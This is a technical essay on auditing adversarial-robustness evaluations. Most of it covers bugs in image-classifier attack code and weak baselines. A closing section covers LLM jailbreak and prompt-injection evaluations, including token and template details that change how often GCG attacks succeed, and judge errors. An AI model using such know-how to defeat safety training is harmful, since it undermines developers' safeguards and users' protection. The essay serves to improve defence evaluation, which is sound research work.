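The reviewer next runs the cat image through the model twice, once alone and once in a batch with other images, and compares the logits. If they differ by more than rounding error, the model is probably in training mode. Many networks use batch normalisation, which rescales the network's internal signals using fixed averages in inference mode but the current batch's averages in training mode. The cat's label can then depend on the other images in the batch. Training mode also updates the stored averages, so the model changes while the attack runs. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, adds randomness that nobody intended as a defence.

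Leaving a model in training mode during evaluation can raise or lower its measured robust accuracy. The accuracy can rise because the model may change between the attack and the scoring, so that the adversarial examples stop working. Zimmermann and colleagues found that the batch-normalization averages were not frozen in the Sarkar evaluation. When they froze the averages and lengthened the attack, robust accuracy fell from 60.15% to 1% or less. Comparing a checksum of the model's stored numbers before and after the attack would reveal this bug. In PyTorch, a common machine-learning library, the bug can come from calling `no_grad()`, which only turns off gradients, instead of `eval()`, which switches the model to inference mode and leaves gradients on.

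The attack needs each image's true label. If the code supplies no label, some attack libraries use the model's own prediction instead, so the attack may correct the model's mistakes, as in the EMPIR evaluation. This bug can raise robust accuracy only on images that the model gets wrong without an attack, so it can add at most ten points for a model with 90% clean accuracy. An auditor can check for the bug by confirming that none of those images count as robust.

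Reviewers should also check how the paper defines a successful attack. Carlini and colleagues note that some papers count any change in the model's label as an adversarial example, even when the original label was wrong. Under that definition, an attack succeeds even if it corrects the model's mistake.

### Inside the attack

Calling `detach`, or converting an image to another format partway through, can cut the gradient's path back to the pixels. If every path is cut, PyTorch normally stops with an error, but the code may catch the error and substitute zeros. A partial cut is harder to notice because the remaining paths still produce a plausible gradient. The earlier attacks on diffusion defences that omitted the guidance paths had this fault. Both kinds of cut weaken the attack and raise the measured robust accuracy. Printing the gradient's size along each path shows where it disappears.

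The reviewer should also search for code that replaces a gradient and ask which non-differentiable step makes it necessary. Sabre's first release had no such step, and Carlini needed to change only the line with the wrapper.

Another quick test is to count how often the attack uses the model. A 100-step PGD attack should make about 100 forward passes, which compute the output, and 100 backward passes, which compute the gradient. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) counted both for 102 implementations of existing attacks. The AutoPGD code from the TorchAttacks library, when run on batches of images, made one forward pass per image and no backward passes. With no limit on the size of the change, it fooled one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model on 10.1% of images, while the original AutoPGD code fooled the model on all of them. The 10.1% were almost certainly images that the model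 already got wrong. On single images, the TorchAttacks version did as well as the original. Cinà and colleagues do not explain the difference, but anyone who had used this version in batches would have reported a robust accuracy close to the model's clean accuracy.

After each step, the projection must measure distance from the original image. The first version of Zhang and colleagues' attack on Ensemble Everything Everywhere failed to do this. In *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, Fort (2025) traced the error to a loop around PGD. The PGD function correctly kept each image within 8/255 of its input, but the loop ran it for up to 20 rounds, each starting from the previous round's output. When Fort repeated the attack, the distance from the original image grew to 15.8/255 in the second round, 23.6/255 in the third and 30.5/255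 in the fourth. The distance could reach 160/255 after 20 rounds, and one image Fort published was at 83/255.

A check on perturbation size inside the PGD function would have passed every time, so the check should come at the end and compare the final image with the original, freshly loaded from disk. The bug made the defence look weaker, with accuracy near zero. Fort measured more than 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100 with a correctly bounded attack, but tested a stronger version of the defence than Zhang and colleagues had attacked, so the difference can't be attributed to the bug alone.

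Clipping to the valid pixel range can make an attack too weak. *Fast Differentiable Clipping-Aware Normalization and Rescaling* (2020) points out that when an attack adds random noise, clipping generally removes some of the perturbation. On a purely black-and-white image, about half of the changes would make black pixels darker or white pixels brighter, so clipping removes them. The ℓ2 size of the noise then falls to about 71% of the budget. The paper proposes scaling up the noise so that it has the right size after clipping.

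The attack should return the best image it found. Pintor and colleagues found that the PGD code in four libraries did not.

### From the attacked image to the score

Evaluation code often loads the model once for the attack and again for scoring. If the two copies differ, the score measures how well adversarial examples transfer between models, and it usually overstates robustness. The simplest test is whether both copies give the same logits for an unaltered input. If the attack uses a simplified copy by design, the scoring must still use the full defence.

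Carlini found that DEEPSEC was designed to make adversarial images on undefended models and replay them on the defended ones, yet it described the results as white-box robustness. His draft compares this to running existing malware on a computer that stores its bytes in an unusual order. The malware would fail, but only because nobody had rewritten it for that machine.

Images can also drop out of the evaluation. Cinà and colleagues found that the original code for the Brendel–Bethge attack crashes unless every image in the batch is misclassified at the start, and that TorchAttacks' version of another attack, DeepFool, can fail with an indexing error. What happens next depends on the evaluation code. In this invented example, the model classifies 900 of 1,000 images correctly, and a working attack would leave 90 of them correct:

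| What the code does | Calculation | Reported robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks and scores every image | 90 / 1,000 | 9.0% |
| Keeps the originals when a batch of 100 crashes | (81 + 90) / 1,000 | 17.1% |
| Divides by the images that were correct at the start | 90 / 900 | 10.0% |

In the second row, 81 images in the batches that ran are still classified correctly after the attack, and the code counts all 90 correctly classified images in the crashed batch as robust. Printing how many images the code loaded, attacked and scored would reveal the mistake.

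DEEPSEC's comparison of two attacks shows that a wrong denominator can reverse a result. LLC takes one step towards the class with the lowest score, and ILLC takes many. Against an adversarially trained model, LLC had a success rate of 39% and ILLC 16.3%, so the weaker attack looked better. Carlini found that DEEPSEC had tested this model only on the images that had already fooled the undefended model, which were 134 of 1,000 for LLC and all 1,000 for ILLC. DEEPSEC did not test LLC's other 866 images, so the 39% represents about 52 images, compared with 163 for ILLC.

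Random seeds affect the last stage in two ways. In a hypothetical case, code may reset the seed before every restart, making ten "random" starts identical and the reported robust accuracy too high. Printing the first few pixel changes of each restart would reveal the error. Results may also vary unexpectedly between runs. When Carlini ran DEEPSEC's FGSM code 16 times, the success rate averaged 32.7% with a standard deviation of 6.8 points. FGSM itself makes no random choices, and drawing a new set of 1,000 images for each run would give a standard deviation of only about 1.5 points. Something else in the code must have varied, but Carlini does not say what.

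### Recomputing the score from saved images

Many of these bugs show up if someone saves the attacked images and scores them again with a separate script. The script should load the original images and the released model itself, without using any of the evaluation code. In pseudocode, for a max-norm budget of 8/255:

```
eps   = 8/255
x, y  = original test images (pixels 0 to 1), true labels
x_adv = saved attack outputs, as floating-point numbers
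model = released weights, in inference mode

assert len(x_adv) == len(x) == number of images in the paper
assert every value in x_adv is finite and between 0 and 1

size = [max(abs(x_adv[i] - x[i])) for each image i]
assert max(size) <= eps + 0.000001
print(median(size) / eps)

robust = [model(x[i]) == y[i] and model(x_adv[i]) == y[i]
          for each image i]
assert sum(robust) == number of robust images in the paper
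```

The size assertion would have caught the bug in Zhang and colleagues' first version, but it doesn't catch the unit bug because 2/255 is within the budget. The printed ratio does catch the unit bug, because PGD usually moves at least one pixel by the full budget, so the ratio should be close to 1, and here it would be 0.25. A lower ratio is normal for attacks that look for the smallest change that works.

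Scoring one image at a time prevents the other images in a batch from affecting the result. Requiring the model to also be right on the original image removes the benefit of attacking the predicted label. The final assertion may need to tolerate a difference of an image or two between computers. For a randomised defence, the script should compare averages over many runs. Python skips assertions when run with the `-O` option, so it is worth changing one saved pixel by 9/255, from 0.5 for example, to confirm that the script fails.

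The saved image files should contain the exact numbers that the model received. JPEG compression alters pixels, and even rounding to 256 levels can undo a successful attack.

Carlini and colleagues ask authors to release a one-line script that runs the full defence on an input. They point out that developers usually write evaluation code to be fast, while an outsider needs code that is simple and correct. Such a script is also well suited to re-scoring.

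Carlini's draft describes a particularly thorough check of this kind on DEEPSEC. He copied the weights of its MNIST model into a different software framework and confirmed that both versions gave the same predictions, with the same confidence, on every training and test image. He then attacked the copy with FGSM from the CleverHans library, and the attack fooled it on 61% of images. The same altered images also fooled the original model 61% of the time, which ruled out a copying error.

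### The same attack in different libraries

Correct evaluation code may still use a weak implementation of an attack. AttackBench tests for this by limiting each implementation to 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. It wraps the model in code that counts the passes and keeps the best adversarial example. Once the attack reaches the limit, the wrapper returns the correct label and a zero gradient, so the attack can make no further progress. Cinà and colleagues tested 20 attacks this way, using code from six libraries and from the attacks' original authors.

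They rank implementations by "optimality". Let ρₐ(ε) be the robust accuracy that attack a leaves at budget ε, and ρ the clean accuracy. An imaginary best attack, a\*, takes the smallest successful change that any tested attack found for each image, and ε₀ is the budget at which a\* reduces accuracy to zero. The score on one model is

$$\xi_a=\frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0-\int_0^{\varepsilon_0}\rho_a(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0-\int_0^{\varepsilon_0}\rho_{a^*}(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon}$$

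The overall score is the average of an attack's scores on several models. Suppose one model classifies four images correctly, and the smallest successful changes any attack found for them are 1, 2, 3 and 4 (in units of 1/255). Then ε₀ is 4, and the area under the best attack's curve is the average of those changes, 2.5. Another attack needs changes of 2, 2, 4 and 8. Only the part of the curve up to 4 counts, so the 8 is counted as 4 and the area is (2 + 2 + 4 + 4)/4 = 3. The attack's score on this model is (4 − 3)/(4 − 2.5), or 67%. A score of 100% means only that an attack matches the best results in the pool, and an attack outside the pool might do better.

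In a 2025 summary, Cinà and colleagues report that AutoPGD's optimality on CIFAR-10 is 90.9% in AdvLib (Adversarial Library) but only 26% in ART (Adversarial Robustness Toolbox). These figures apply only to the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes to all the pixels. For the max norm, AutoPGD's original code scored 97.5% and ART 77.5%. The 2024 paper attributes the 90.9% to the original code, not to AdvLib, and its appendix supports this, because AdvLib's ℓ1 scores for AutoPGD on the five CIFAR-10 models average about 81%.

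Cinà and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to ART's default of running AutoPGD from five random starts, while the other two versions use one. To find the smallest successful change, AttackBench runs AutoPGD at up to ten perturbation budgets, which leaves about 200 passes for each. Five full starts at one budget could use 1,000 passes, so ART's version may run out of passes after trying only two budgets. In an ordinary evaluation at a single budget with no cap on passes, extra starts would normally make the attack stronger, so the 26% doesn't show that ART's AutoPGD would inflate robust accuracy by a similar amount. The restarts may not explain the whole gap, because the original code is a special version for the ℓ1 norm and ART's may not be.

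The original code is not always the best choice either. On ImageNet with the max norm, it scored 39.1%, while AdvLib's version scored 97%. The original used cross-entropy loss, and AdvLib defaults to the logit-ratio loss. For two other attacks, some implementations compute the gradients of two logits separately, which takes two backward passes when one is enough.

AttackBench's figures need checking. Its formula gives a score of zero to an attack that changes nothing, but the appendix lists 61.7% for the TorchAttacks AutoPGD that never computed a gradient. Scores for attacks that rarely succeed may therefore be unreliable. AttackBench also reports 815 experiments, but its breakdown by model and norm adds up to 650.

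The project's online leaderboard can add new attacks without rerunning the old ones. AttackBench's home page gives the same totals as the paper, 102 implementations and 815 comparisons, and warns that faulty attack code may have inflated published results. The paper's scores apply to the library versions available at the time, and later releases may have fixed bugs or changed defaults. A defence paper should therefore name the library, its version and every setting. The reviewer can run that version and another implementation on the same 100 images, then examine the images on which only one of the two succeeds.

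A high rank also doesn't justify using only one attack. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) use the same score to build groups of attacks, repeatedly adding passes to whichever attack gives the largest improvement per pass. Some attacks were worth running for only 100 to 200 of a possible 1,000 passes. With 4,000 passes in total, their ℓ2 group matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 of 13 models not used to build it.

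### Shared bugs in DEEPSEC

A bug in a shared platform can affect every comparison that researchers make with it. DEEPSEC, which Ling and colleagues presented at IEEE S&P, offered 16 attacks and 13 defences in one package. In a poster at the same conference, Carlini examined four of the attacks and one defence, and found at least one significant flaw in each.

In DEEPSEC, Ling and colleagues reported a 30.4% success rate for FGSM on MNIST at ε = 0.3, whereas Carlini's implementation reached 66% on the same model. Chance can't explain the difference, because 66% is almost five standard deviations above the average for DEEPSEC's code, while 30.4% is well within the run-to-run variation Carlini found in it. JSMA, an attack that alters a few pixels, succeeded 76% of the time in DEEPSEC and 95% in CleverHans. DEEPSEC's PGD reached 82.4%, although earlier work had reported 100%.

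The faulty defence was DEEPSEC's version of Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training. It mixed unaltered images into the training loss, used a smaller network than the method requires, and trained for 20 passes through the data instead of 83. Ling and colleagues concluded that a weaker form of adversarial training worked better, contradicting earlier results. Carlini thinks these differences may explain that conclusion.

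DEEPSEC's scoring was also faulty. It averaged results over attacks that used different norms, so a robustness of 60% meant robustness against an attacker who picks a norm and an attack at random. For defences that detect adversarial examples, Carlini's draft reports that Ling and colleagues adjusted the detection threshold for each attack, which a real defender could not do without knowing which attack was coming. They did this to equalise the false alarm rates, but the rates still ranged from 1.5% to 9%.

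Correct open-source versions of all five methods already existed in CleverHans, and Carlini's main advice is to compare any new implementation with an existing one. Ling and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply, but they released their code and models, so other researchers can repeat the FGSM comparison without relying on Carlini's account.

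## Comparing against correct baselines

A paper that proposes a defence usually claims an improvement, which is a difference between two scores. Suppose a new defence has a correctly measured robust accuracy of 52%, and the best earlier defence reaches 50% when trained properly. If the authors train their copy of the earlier defence badly and it scores 40%, they will report an improvement of 12 percentage points instead of 2. Checking the evaluation of the new defence won't reveal the mistake, because that evaluation is correct. The authors also have little reason to look for the mistake, because a weak baseline makes their defence look better. DEEPSEC's undertrained version of adversarial training was such a baseline.

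### Reproducing a known result first

The baseline and the new defence normally share the code that loads images, trains models, runs attacks and counts successes, so a baseline with a well-established score can be used to test that code. Authors can first download the released model of an earlier defence and attack it with their own code. This involves no training, so on the full test set the result should be very close to the published figure for the same attack. They can then train the earlier defence themselves and attack their copy.

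| Released model | Retrained copy | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the published score | Matches | The shared code is probably sound |
| Scores too high | Scores too high | The attack is too weak, probably for the new defence too |
| Scores too low | Scores too low | The attack exceeds the budget, or the code loads images wrongly |
| Matches | Scores too low | The training is faulty |

An attack that is better than any before it would also produce the result in the third row, but the saved images will show whether it stayed within the budget. The test is still necessary when the attack comes from a public library because, as Cinà and colleagues point out, library developers often rewrite attacks without checking them against the original code.

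### What a fair comparison requires

Authors should report each earlier defence at the lowest accuracy any valid attack has reached. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a defence first reported at 99% accuracy, which later work reduced to 80%. Later papers should report 80%, because the 99% was wrong. Carlini and colleagues also warn against comparing two defences on different attacks, which leads to statements such as "A is better against one attack and B against another". Scoring each image against every attack, under the same threat model, avoids this.

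The two defences should also use the same data and the same network. Scores from the CIFAR-10 leaderboard of RobustBench, at a budget of 8/255, show how much each of these can matter when the method stays the same:

| Method | What changed | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021) | Small network (PreActResNet-18) to very large one (WideResNet-106-16) | 56.66% to 64.58% |
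| *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training* (2020) | No extra training data to extra data, same network | 57.14% to 65.87% |

A large network and extra data each add about eight points, more than most new defences claim to add. If a paper tests its own method with both and copies the baseline's score from a paper that used neither, readers can learn almost nothing about the method from the comparison.

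Tuning is harder to match, because authors know their own method best and may try dozens of settings for it while running the baseline once with its defaults. *SORA* (2026), a paper on computationally efficient adversarial training, describes a sensible way to avoid this. It used the same settings for its own method on every dataset and network, but adjusted the baselines where necessary and used previously optimised settings for them where available. Any remaining bias should favour the baselines, which makes a lead over them more believable. It would also help if authors reported how many settings they tried for each method.

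Authors should explain every difference from a published score. A lower score may be reasonable if the network is smaller or the training shorter, but readers can't distinguish that from a bug unless the paper describes what changed.

### Sabre's adversarial training baseline

According to Carlini, the Sabre paper reports that attacks on an adversarially trained MNIST model succeed more than 70% of the time at ε = 0.3, when the expected figure was about 11%. This means the baseline's robust accuracy was about 30% when it should have been about 89%. A defence with 95% robust accuracy would appear to gain 65 points over the wrong baseline, but would gain only 6 over the correct one. Carlini notes that a reviewer who knew the literature should have spotted the error, while a newcomer would have believed the defence was a huge advance. The paper also left out the defences that had improved on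 adversarial training since 2018.

Diallo and Patras replied that they had used a public implementation of adversarial training. They attributed the low score to training with a 7-step PGD attack, whereas the published result came from 40-step training.

Seven attack steps is a common choice for adversarial training on CIFAR-10, where the usual perturbation budget is about a tenth as large as on MNIST. On MNIST, seven steps may be too few for the training attack to cover the budget. With a step size of 0.01, for instance, 7 steps can move a pixel by only 0.07, while 40 steps can move it by 0.4, which is more than enough. A model trained with 7 such steps would rarely be trained on the perturbations it later has to withstand.

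Three runs would test the explanation, the first of which needs no training because Mądry and colleagues' MNIST model is public:

1. Attack the public model with Sabre's evaluation code. If the success rate is far above 11%, the fault is in the evaluation and the number of training steps is irrelevant.
2. Train a new model with Sabre's baseline code, changing only the number of steps from 7 to 40. If the explanation is right, the success rate should fall to somewhere near 11%. If it stays around 70%, the training code has another fault.
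3. Train with 7 larger steps, of 0.06 for example, which together can cover the budget. A good result here would mean that the step size was to blame, and that the authors could have had a proper baseline at no extra cost.

Neither Carlini's paper nor the reply reports any of these runs, so the cause is still unknown. Carlini says the baseline was implemented incorrectly, which may be too strong if the 7 steps were deliberate.

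Diallo and Patras say they chose settings that would treat all the defences equally. Even if they did, the comparison doesn't show whether Sabre beats adversarial training. If Sabre's own classifier also had 7-step training, the comparison fairly measures what the preprocessor adds to a weakly trained classifier. That result is useful, but the table should also include the 40-step result, with both labelled.

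### Comparing with a defence that others have broken

The Sabre paper also uses ME-Net as a baseline, which Tramèr and colleagues had broken in 2020. Carlini reports that Diallo and Patras knew about the break but did not mention it in their paper or try a similar attack on Sabre.

They said they included ME-Net because it works somewhat like Sabre and scores well under the evaluation its own developers proposed. They added that they had used it only for benchmarking and had not presented it as secure. They also said that the attack that broke ME-Net was AutoAttack, which they had run on Sabre.

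The similarity is a good reason to include ME-Net, but an even better reason to repeat the attack that broke it. The attack Carlini refers to relied on BPDA, which AutoAttack doesn't include, so running AutoAttack on Sabre was no substitute.

An inflated score for ME-Net makes Sabre's lead look smaller, if anything, but it also hides evidence that the attack is too weak. If an evaluation reports 50% accuracy for adversarially trained ME-Net when the true figure is known to be 32% or less, the attack is too weak for at least one defence that cleans up images. Sabre is another such defence, and Carlini says that the two mask gradients in very similar ways. Including a broken defence in a comparison is a useful test of the attack, provided that the paper gives the defence's corrected score and uses an attack that can reproduce it.

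### RobustBench as a source of baselines

RobustBench helps researchers avoid many of these mistakes. Its leaderboards list each model's architecture, clean accuracy, and robust accuracy at a fixed perturbation budget, and note whether the model used extra data. Croce and colleagues run AutoAttack on submitted models instead of accepting reported figures. Their library can load any of more than 80 of these models with one line of code and run the standard evaluation with another, so reproducing a known score takes little effort. However, RobustBench has no MNIST leaderboard, which is one reason a wrong MNIST baseline is easier to miss.

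A separate column gives the "best known" robust accuracy, the lowest that AutoAttack or any other accepted evaluation has reached. A new paper should cite this figure.

RobustBench excludes defences that have mostly zero gradients, make random choices or solve an optimisation problem for each image. Zero-gradient models each need BPDA fitted by hand, random choices change the definition of robust accuracy, and with per-image optimisation, gradients take a lot of computation or are hard to compute at all. Croce and colleagues accept that these exclusions may bias the leaderboard, and say they will lift them if reliable standard attacks appear. They also say they know of no competitive defence that relies only on zero gradients. The rules would exclude DiffPure for its randomness and Sabre's third release for its zero gradients. Researchers with such a defence can still take baselines from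 the leaderboard, but they have to evaluate their own model separately.

The table below lists the leading entries on the four main leaderboards in 2026. The first two rows give the best known accuracy as of April. The last two come from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which gives only AutoAttack scores.

| Leaderboard | Budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, max norm | 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
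| CIFAR-100, max norm | 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet, max norm | 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 norm | 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% |

The last two figures may be too high. Both belong to MeanSparse, which takes an adversarially trained model and removes small variations around the average from its internal features. Bunzel's AutoAttack ranking also puts MeanSparse first on the other two leaderboards, but there its best known accuracy is lower than that of the models it was built on. The same thing happened to an earlier defence that added a "neural ODE" block, a layer that computes its output by solving a differential equation:

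| Added component | Original model | With component, AutoAttack | With component, best known |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-10, another model | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse, RobustBench's CIFAR-100 board | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| Neural ODE block, CIFAR-10 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

In each case the component seemed to add between one and five points, and a better attack removed all of the gain. AutoPGD with BPDA did this for MeanSparse, and AutoAttack combined with adversarial examples made on the original model did it for the neural ODE block. Any defence built on a public model should be tested with such examples, since the original model is the most similar substitute an attacker could use.

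Bunzel found in July 2026 that the newest model on the leaderboards dated from 2024. Authors can't assume the top entry is the best defence available, so they should also search for later work.

### When better training explains the gain

A new method can also beat adversarial training because its authors trained it better. *Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) showed that adding early stopping to adversarial training could match the gains of several newer methods. During adversarial training, accuracy on attacked test images often peaks and then falls while the training loss keeps improving. Early stopping keeps a version of the model from near that peak, chosen using separate validation images. If a paper applies early stopping only to the new method, the baseline scores lower for a reason unrelated to the method. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial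 Training* (Pang and colleagues, 2021) made a similar argument about basic training settings.

The CIFAR-10 leaderboard is consistent with this but can't prove it. Mądry and colleagues' model scores 44.04% and TRADES 53.08%. The Rice model scores 53.42% and the Pang model 54.39%, but both use networks twice as wide as those in the other two, so part of their advantage may come from the extra width.

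Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, later found the same sensitivity on larger images, where small changes to the network and training scheme had a large effect on robustness. The most important change replaced the first stage of the network, which cuts the image into patches, with a few convolutional layers. A defence that happens to use the better first stage would look like an advance over a baseline that doesn't.

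Simple baselines can be overrated too. Brooks, Davel and Mouton (2025), in *Does simple trump complex?*, compared two training methods that try to push images further from the decision boundary. The simple one estimates the distance from a single gradient. The complex one, DyART, searches for the boundary and calculates more accurately how training will move it. Brooks and colleagues added parts of DyART to the simple method one at a time, on CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

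| Method | AutoPGD, cross-entropy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Simple method | 14.29% | 0% |
| With a warm-up period and a new loss, weight 25 | 26.78% | 0% |
| The same, weight 1,000 | 49.26% | 0.13% |
| DyART | 33.52% | 33.24% |

Under AutoPGD alone, changing one weight nearly doubled the simple method's accuracy and put it well ahead of DyART. AutoAttack reduced that version's accuracy to almost zero but barely changed DyART's. Brooks and colleagues report both results, but they still conclude that the warm-up and the new loss improve robustness, even though only the results from AutoPGD, the weaker attack, support this.

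Their DyART score also shows why departures from the original setup need explaining. RobustBench lists DyART at 63.89%, almost twice their 33.24%. They used a smaller network and left out both the 10 million synthetic training images and weight averaging, which could plausibly explain the gap. They state these changes clearly but do not report a run with the original setup, so a fault in their version remains possible. They also tuned the loss weight for the simple method but copied the DyART-specific settings from a paper that used other networks, so DyART may have been undertuned.

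### The cost in clean accuracy

Most papers compare their defence with other defences and omit the undefended network, so a reader who sees 84% clean accuracy can't tell whether the defence lowered it by 2 points or 10. Bunzel calculated this drop for the models on RobustBench. Where a score existed for exactly the same network without adversarial training, the average drop under the max norm was 7.9 points on CIFAR-10, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet.

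These figures depend on the undefended baseline, which can be wrong. For about half of the models, Bunzel had to use a related network as the baseline instead of an undefended version of the same network. As a result, the top ℓ2 model came out 0.17 points more accurate than its baseline, which was a smaller network. Scores for the same network can also differ. Bunzel uses 96.0% for an undefended WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10, while RobustBench's copy scores 94.78%. Authors can avoid both problems by training an undefended copy of their network with their own code and data, which takes a fraction of the time that adversarial training does.

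## Evaluation errors in defences for language models

Defences for large language models are meant to stop two kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, a user words a request so that the model helps with something its developer forbids. In a prompt injection, someone plants instructions in material the model will read, such as an email, so that the model acts against its user. Papers usually report the attack success rate, and if a bug weakens the attack, the result still overstates how well the defence works. But testing a language model involves more stages than testing an image classifier, and errors at some of them make the defence look worse than it is.

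Text has no agreed perturbation budget, because an attacker can normally type anything, so checks that depend on ε, such as the grey-image bound, have no counterpart. An attack also has to swap whole tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list, instead of slightly changing pixel values. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, point out that researchers have not settled on a way to measure how hard a model is to break. Success is harder to recognise than it is for images, because it depends on whether a reply is harmful, which is usually decided by another model, called a judge. A model that refuses every request is useless but has a perfect attack success rate of 0%.

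### Templates, tokens and batches

*AdversariaLLM* (2025), by Beyer, Dornbusch and colleagues, presents a toolbox for testing language models against jailbreaks and a companion package, JudgeZoo, with 13 judges. Its developers corrected several errors they had found in existing tools.

Some of the errors concern chat templates. A chat model requires each conversation to be in a set format, with control tokens marking where each speaker's turn begins and ends. Some models in the widely used Hugging Face library come with a template that differs from the developer's own, or with the wrong padding or end-of-turn tokens.

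A missing space in the evaluation code can make a model look more robust than it is. Llama 2 begins every reply with a whitespace token, which disappears when the software displays the text. Many attacks search for an input that makes the model open its reply with a chosen phrase. If the code omits the whitespace token from that phrase, the attack aims for an opening that the model would almost never produce. Beyer and colleagues tested this on 100 harmful requests with GCG, a gradient-guided search over tokens. GCG succeeded on 91% of them with the whitespace token and 63% without it.

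This experiment helps to interpret the main claim in *AdversariaLLM*, that corrections to token handling raise attack success by up to 28% on some models. The paper does not specify whether this is a relative increase or a difference in percentage points. It is almost certainly percentage points, because the increase from 63% to 91% is 28 points (44% in relative terms) and both experiments ran GCG on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. Beyer and colleagues also describe a fall from 85% to 71% as "14% lower", so they seem to use the percent sign for points. The two experiments used different selections of requests, so the exact match may be partly luck.

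Other details changed GCG's success against Llama 3.1 8B, again on 100 requests:

| Change from the reference setup | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None (template recommended by Meta, strict token filter) | 77% |
| Hugging Face's template | 85% |
| Older token filter | 78% |
| Non-ASCII characters allowed | 73% |
| Model weights rounded to 8 bits | 71% |
| No system message | 47% |

With 100 requests, each figure is uncertain by seven to ten points, so most of the differences could be noise, but the 30-point drop without a system message (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) is too large to be noise. The Hugging Face template, if anything, made the attack look stronger, so an auditor can't assume that a wrong template always favours the defence.

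Unreachable token sequences, which no typed text can produce, make attacks look stronger than they are. Suppose a model's token list contains "foot", "ball" and "football". An attack that works directly on tokens might break the model with "foot" followed by "ball", but anyone who types those letters will send the single token "football", so the attack fails outside the laboratory. Existing tools check for this by converting the attacker's part of the input to text and back, which misses tokens that merge with the text on either side. *AdversariaLLM* checks the whole conversation. Across 750,000 candidate inputs from 3,000 GCG runs, it rejected 56.4%, compared with 54.7% for the older filter. About 4% of the candidates that passed the older filter were therefore unreachable, and in some cases up to 15%.

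The correction affected 94% of the runs, but the share of reported attacks that were impossible may be smaller, because a run could produce a few unreachable candidates without choosing any of them. In the table, the older filter raised attack success by only one point.

The third problem arises when an evaluator runs many conversations at once and pads the shorter ones to equal length. If the model always picks its most likely next token, each reply should be almost identical to the one it gives when that conversation runs alone. On Llama 3.1 8B, the standard code matched the single-run reply 19% of the time, and *AdversariaLLM*'s code matched it 71% of the time.

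These two percentages are hard to reconcile with the appendix. If 71% of replies matched for the full 256 tokens, the average matching stretch would be at least 182 tokens, but the appendix gives 53. Many replies may have been much shorter than 256 tokens, or the figures may come from different tests. The stated average improvement of 2.12 times is also doubtful, because the printed averages of 22.1 and 55.6 matching tokens give a ratio of 2.5.

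R2D2, which is adversarially trained against GCG, was the most affected model. With the standard code, its batched replies matched its single-run replies for an average of 0.45 tokens, compared with 110 with the new code. A standard batched evaluation of R2D2 therefore scores replies that the model would not give if each conversation were run separately. *AdversariaLLM* doesn't measure the effect on attack success rates, which could rise or fall. Rerunning 50 conversations one at a time would show whether an evaluation has this problem.

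These bugs don't make all published attack results unreliable. *Jailbreak Foundry*, presented at ICML 2026, rebuilt 30 published attacks in one common setup and usually matched the original success rates. However, the rates can also match when the original and rebuilt versions contain the same error.

### How a judge changes the score

Let α be the true attack success rate. A judge has a true-positive rate (TPR), the share of harmful replies it flags, and a false-positive rate (FPR), the share of harmless replies it flags. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the rate that an evaluation will report on average:

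$$m=\mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha+\mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

A judge's false positives overstate the attack's success, and the harmful replies it misses make the defence look stronger than it is. In one example, two models both have a true attack success rate of 50%, and the judge is 80% accurate on each. The measured rates are 46% for one model and 60% for the other, because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on them.

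Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, tested four judges on 596 replies that people had already labelled. One was a classifier trained for the task, and the other three were small general-purpose models with a short instruction to act as judge. The published precision (the share of flagged replies that are harmful) and recall (another name for the TPR) are enough to work out the success rate each judge would report:

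| Who decides | Precision | Recall | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human majority | – | – | 45% |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 3% |

A paper could report anything from 3% to 53% for the same replies. Gao did not tune the instruction, so better wording might have helped the three general-purpose models. Adding harmless text around a harmful reply changed their verdicts in 57% to 100% of cases, compared with 3.4% for the classifier.

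In this invented example, a judge reverses the ranking of two defences tested on the same 1,000 harmful requests. Defence A makes the model produce rambling text that mentions the forbidden topic but helps nobody, and the judge flags 20% of these harmless replies as harmful. Defence B makes the model refuse plainly, and the judge flags 2% of its harmless replies. The judge catches 90% of the harmful replies under either defence.

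| | Defence A | Defence B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies | 100 | 200 |
| Harmful replies flagged | 90 | 180 |
| Harmless replies flagged | 180 | 16 |
| Reported attack success | 27.0% | 19.6% |
| True attack success | 10% | 20% |

Defence A is twice as good but looks worse. If the auditor knows the judge's error rates for each defence, rearranging the formula recovers the true figures:

$$\alpha=\frac{m-\mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}}$$

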